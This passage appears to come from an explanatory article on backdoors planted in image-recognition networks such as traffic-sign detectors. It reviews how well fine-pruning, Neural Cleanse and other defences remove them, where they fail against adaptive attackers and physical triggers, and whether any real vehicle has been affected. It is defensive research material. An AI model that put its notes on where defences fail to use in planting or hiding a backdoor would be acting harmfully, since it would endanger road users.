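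Liu and colleagues did not test the backdoor that makes a detector read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Their other two attacks were targeted, and fine-pruning nearly eliminated both. In one, a pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person, and the success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. The other added a noise pattern to spoken digits, and its success rate fell from 77 to 2 per cent. A targeted sign backdoor might be equally easy to remove, though these rates count only the errors that produce the attacker's chosen label.

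Someone adapting the American detector to Swedish signs could also try pruning the shared layers with clean Swedish images before training the new fully connected ones. The traffic signs in Liu and colleagues' tests were all American, so their results don't show how well this would work. Pruning might leave at least some of the trigger neurons in place, because they also responded to clean Swedish signs.

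Attackers can also prepare for a known defence. Pang and colleagues found that most defences were ineffective against attackers who did this, but that combining complementary defences made them much more robust.

### Do the defences hold up on harder problems?

Most published backdoor defences have never been tested on anything like a street scene. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, a 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. About 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, and only about 20 per cent on ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58 per cent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

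The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments, with each defence at its default settings. Several defences that did well on digits failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor working or destroying the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Only one, Metasift, kept accuracy high and brought the attack success rate close to zero. But Metasift works on the training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who downloads a trained network.

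In a smaller test on digits and CIFAR-100, however, *Neural Cleanse* and two similar methods generally detected successful *BadNets* attacks, the type that matters here, but missed a successful clean-label attack. The review didn't cover traffic signs or detectors. The reviewers also acknowledge that some defences may have done worse with default settings than they would with careful tuning.

A defence can also damage a network that has no backdoor. In one test on such CIFAR-100 networks, average clean accuracy after treatment ranged from 3.6 to 82.4 per cent, depending on the defence. A user who treats every download as suspect needs a method near the top of that range. The test didn't include fine-pruning, which slightly raised clean accuracy in the sign experiment, but that detector did have a backdoor.

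To succeed, a defence for a detector must also restore the right label. A defence that only stops the label "speed limit" from appearing could leave a stop sign unrecognised, and the car might still drive past it. Defences restore the right label less consistently on photographs of physical triggers than on images edited to add the trigger, so a company that tests its repaired detector only on edited images may misjudge how well it will work on the road.

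Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved scientific problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. Current methods can reduce the threat, but a user can't be certain that nothing is left. TrojAI focused mainly on detection for several years and turned to removal only towards its end, so its work on removal is less mature.

### Has this happened in a real vehicle?

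In all the road-sign experiments described here, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None of these studies reports a backdoored sign detector in a vehicle in use. The Tesla system's mistake with a stop sign came from an adversarial patch, not a backdoor.

The lack of a case in these studies is only weak evidence that there has never been one. The studies did not test car makers' detectors for backdoors, and a manufacturer that found one might fix it without telling anyone. An investigator who learned that a car had misread a stickered stop sign would have trouble ruling out an ordinary error or a natural weakness. To show there was a backdoor, they would need the network itself and an honestly trained one for comparison. Proof that someone had planted it would probably have to come from the training data or the records of whoever trained the network.
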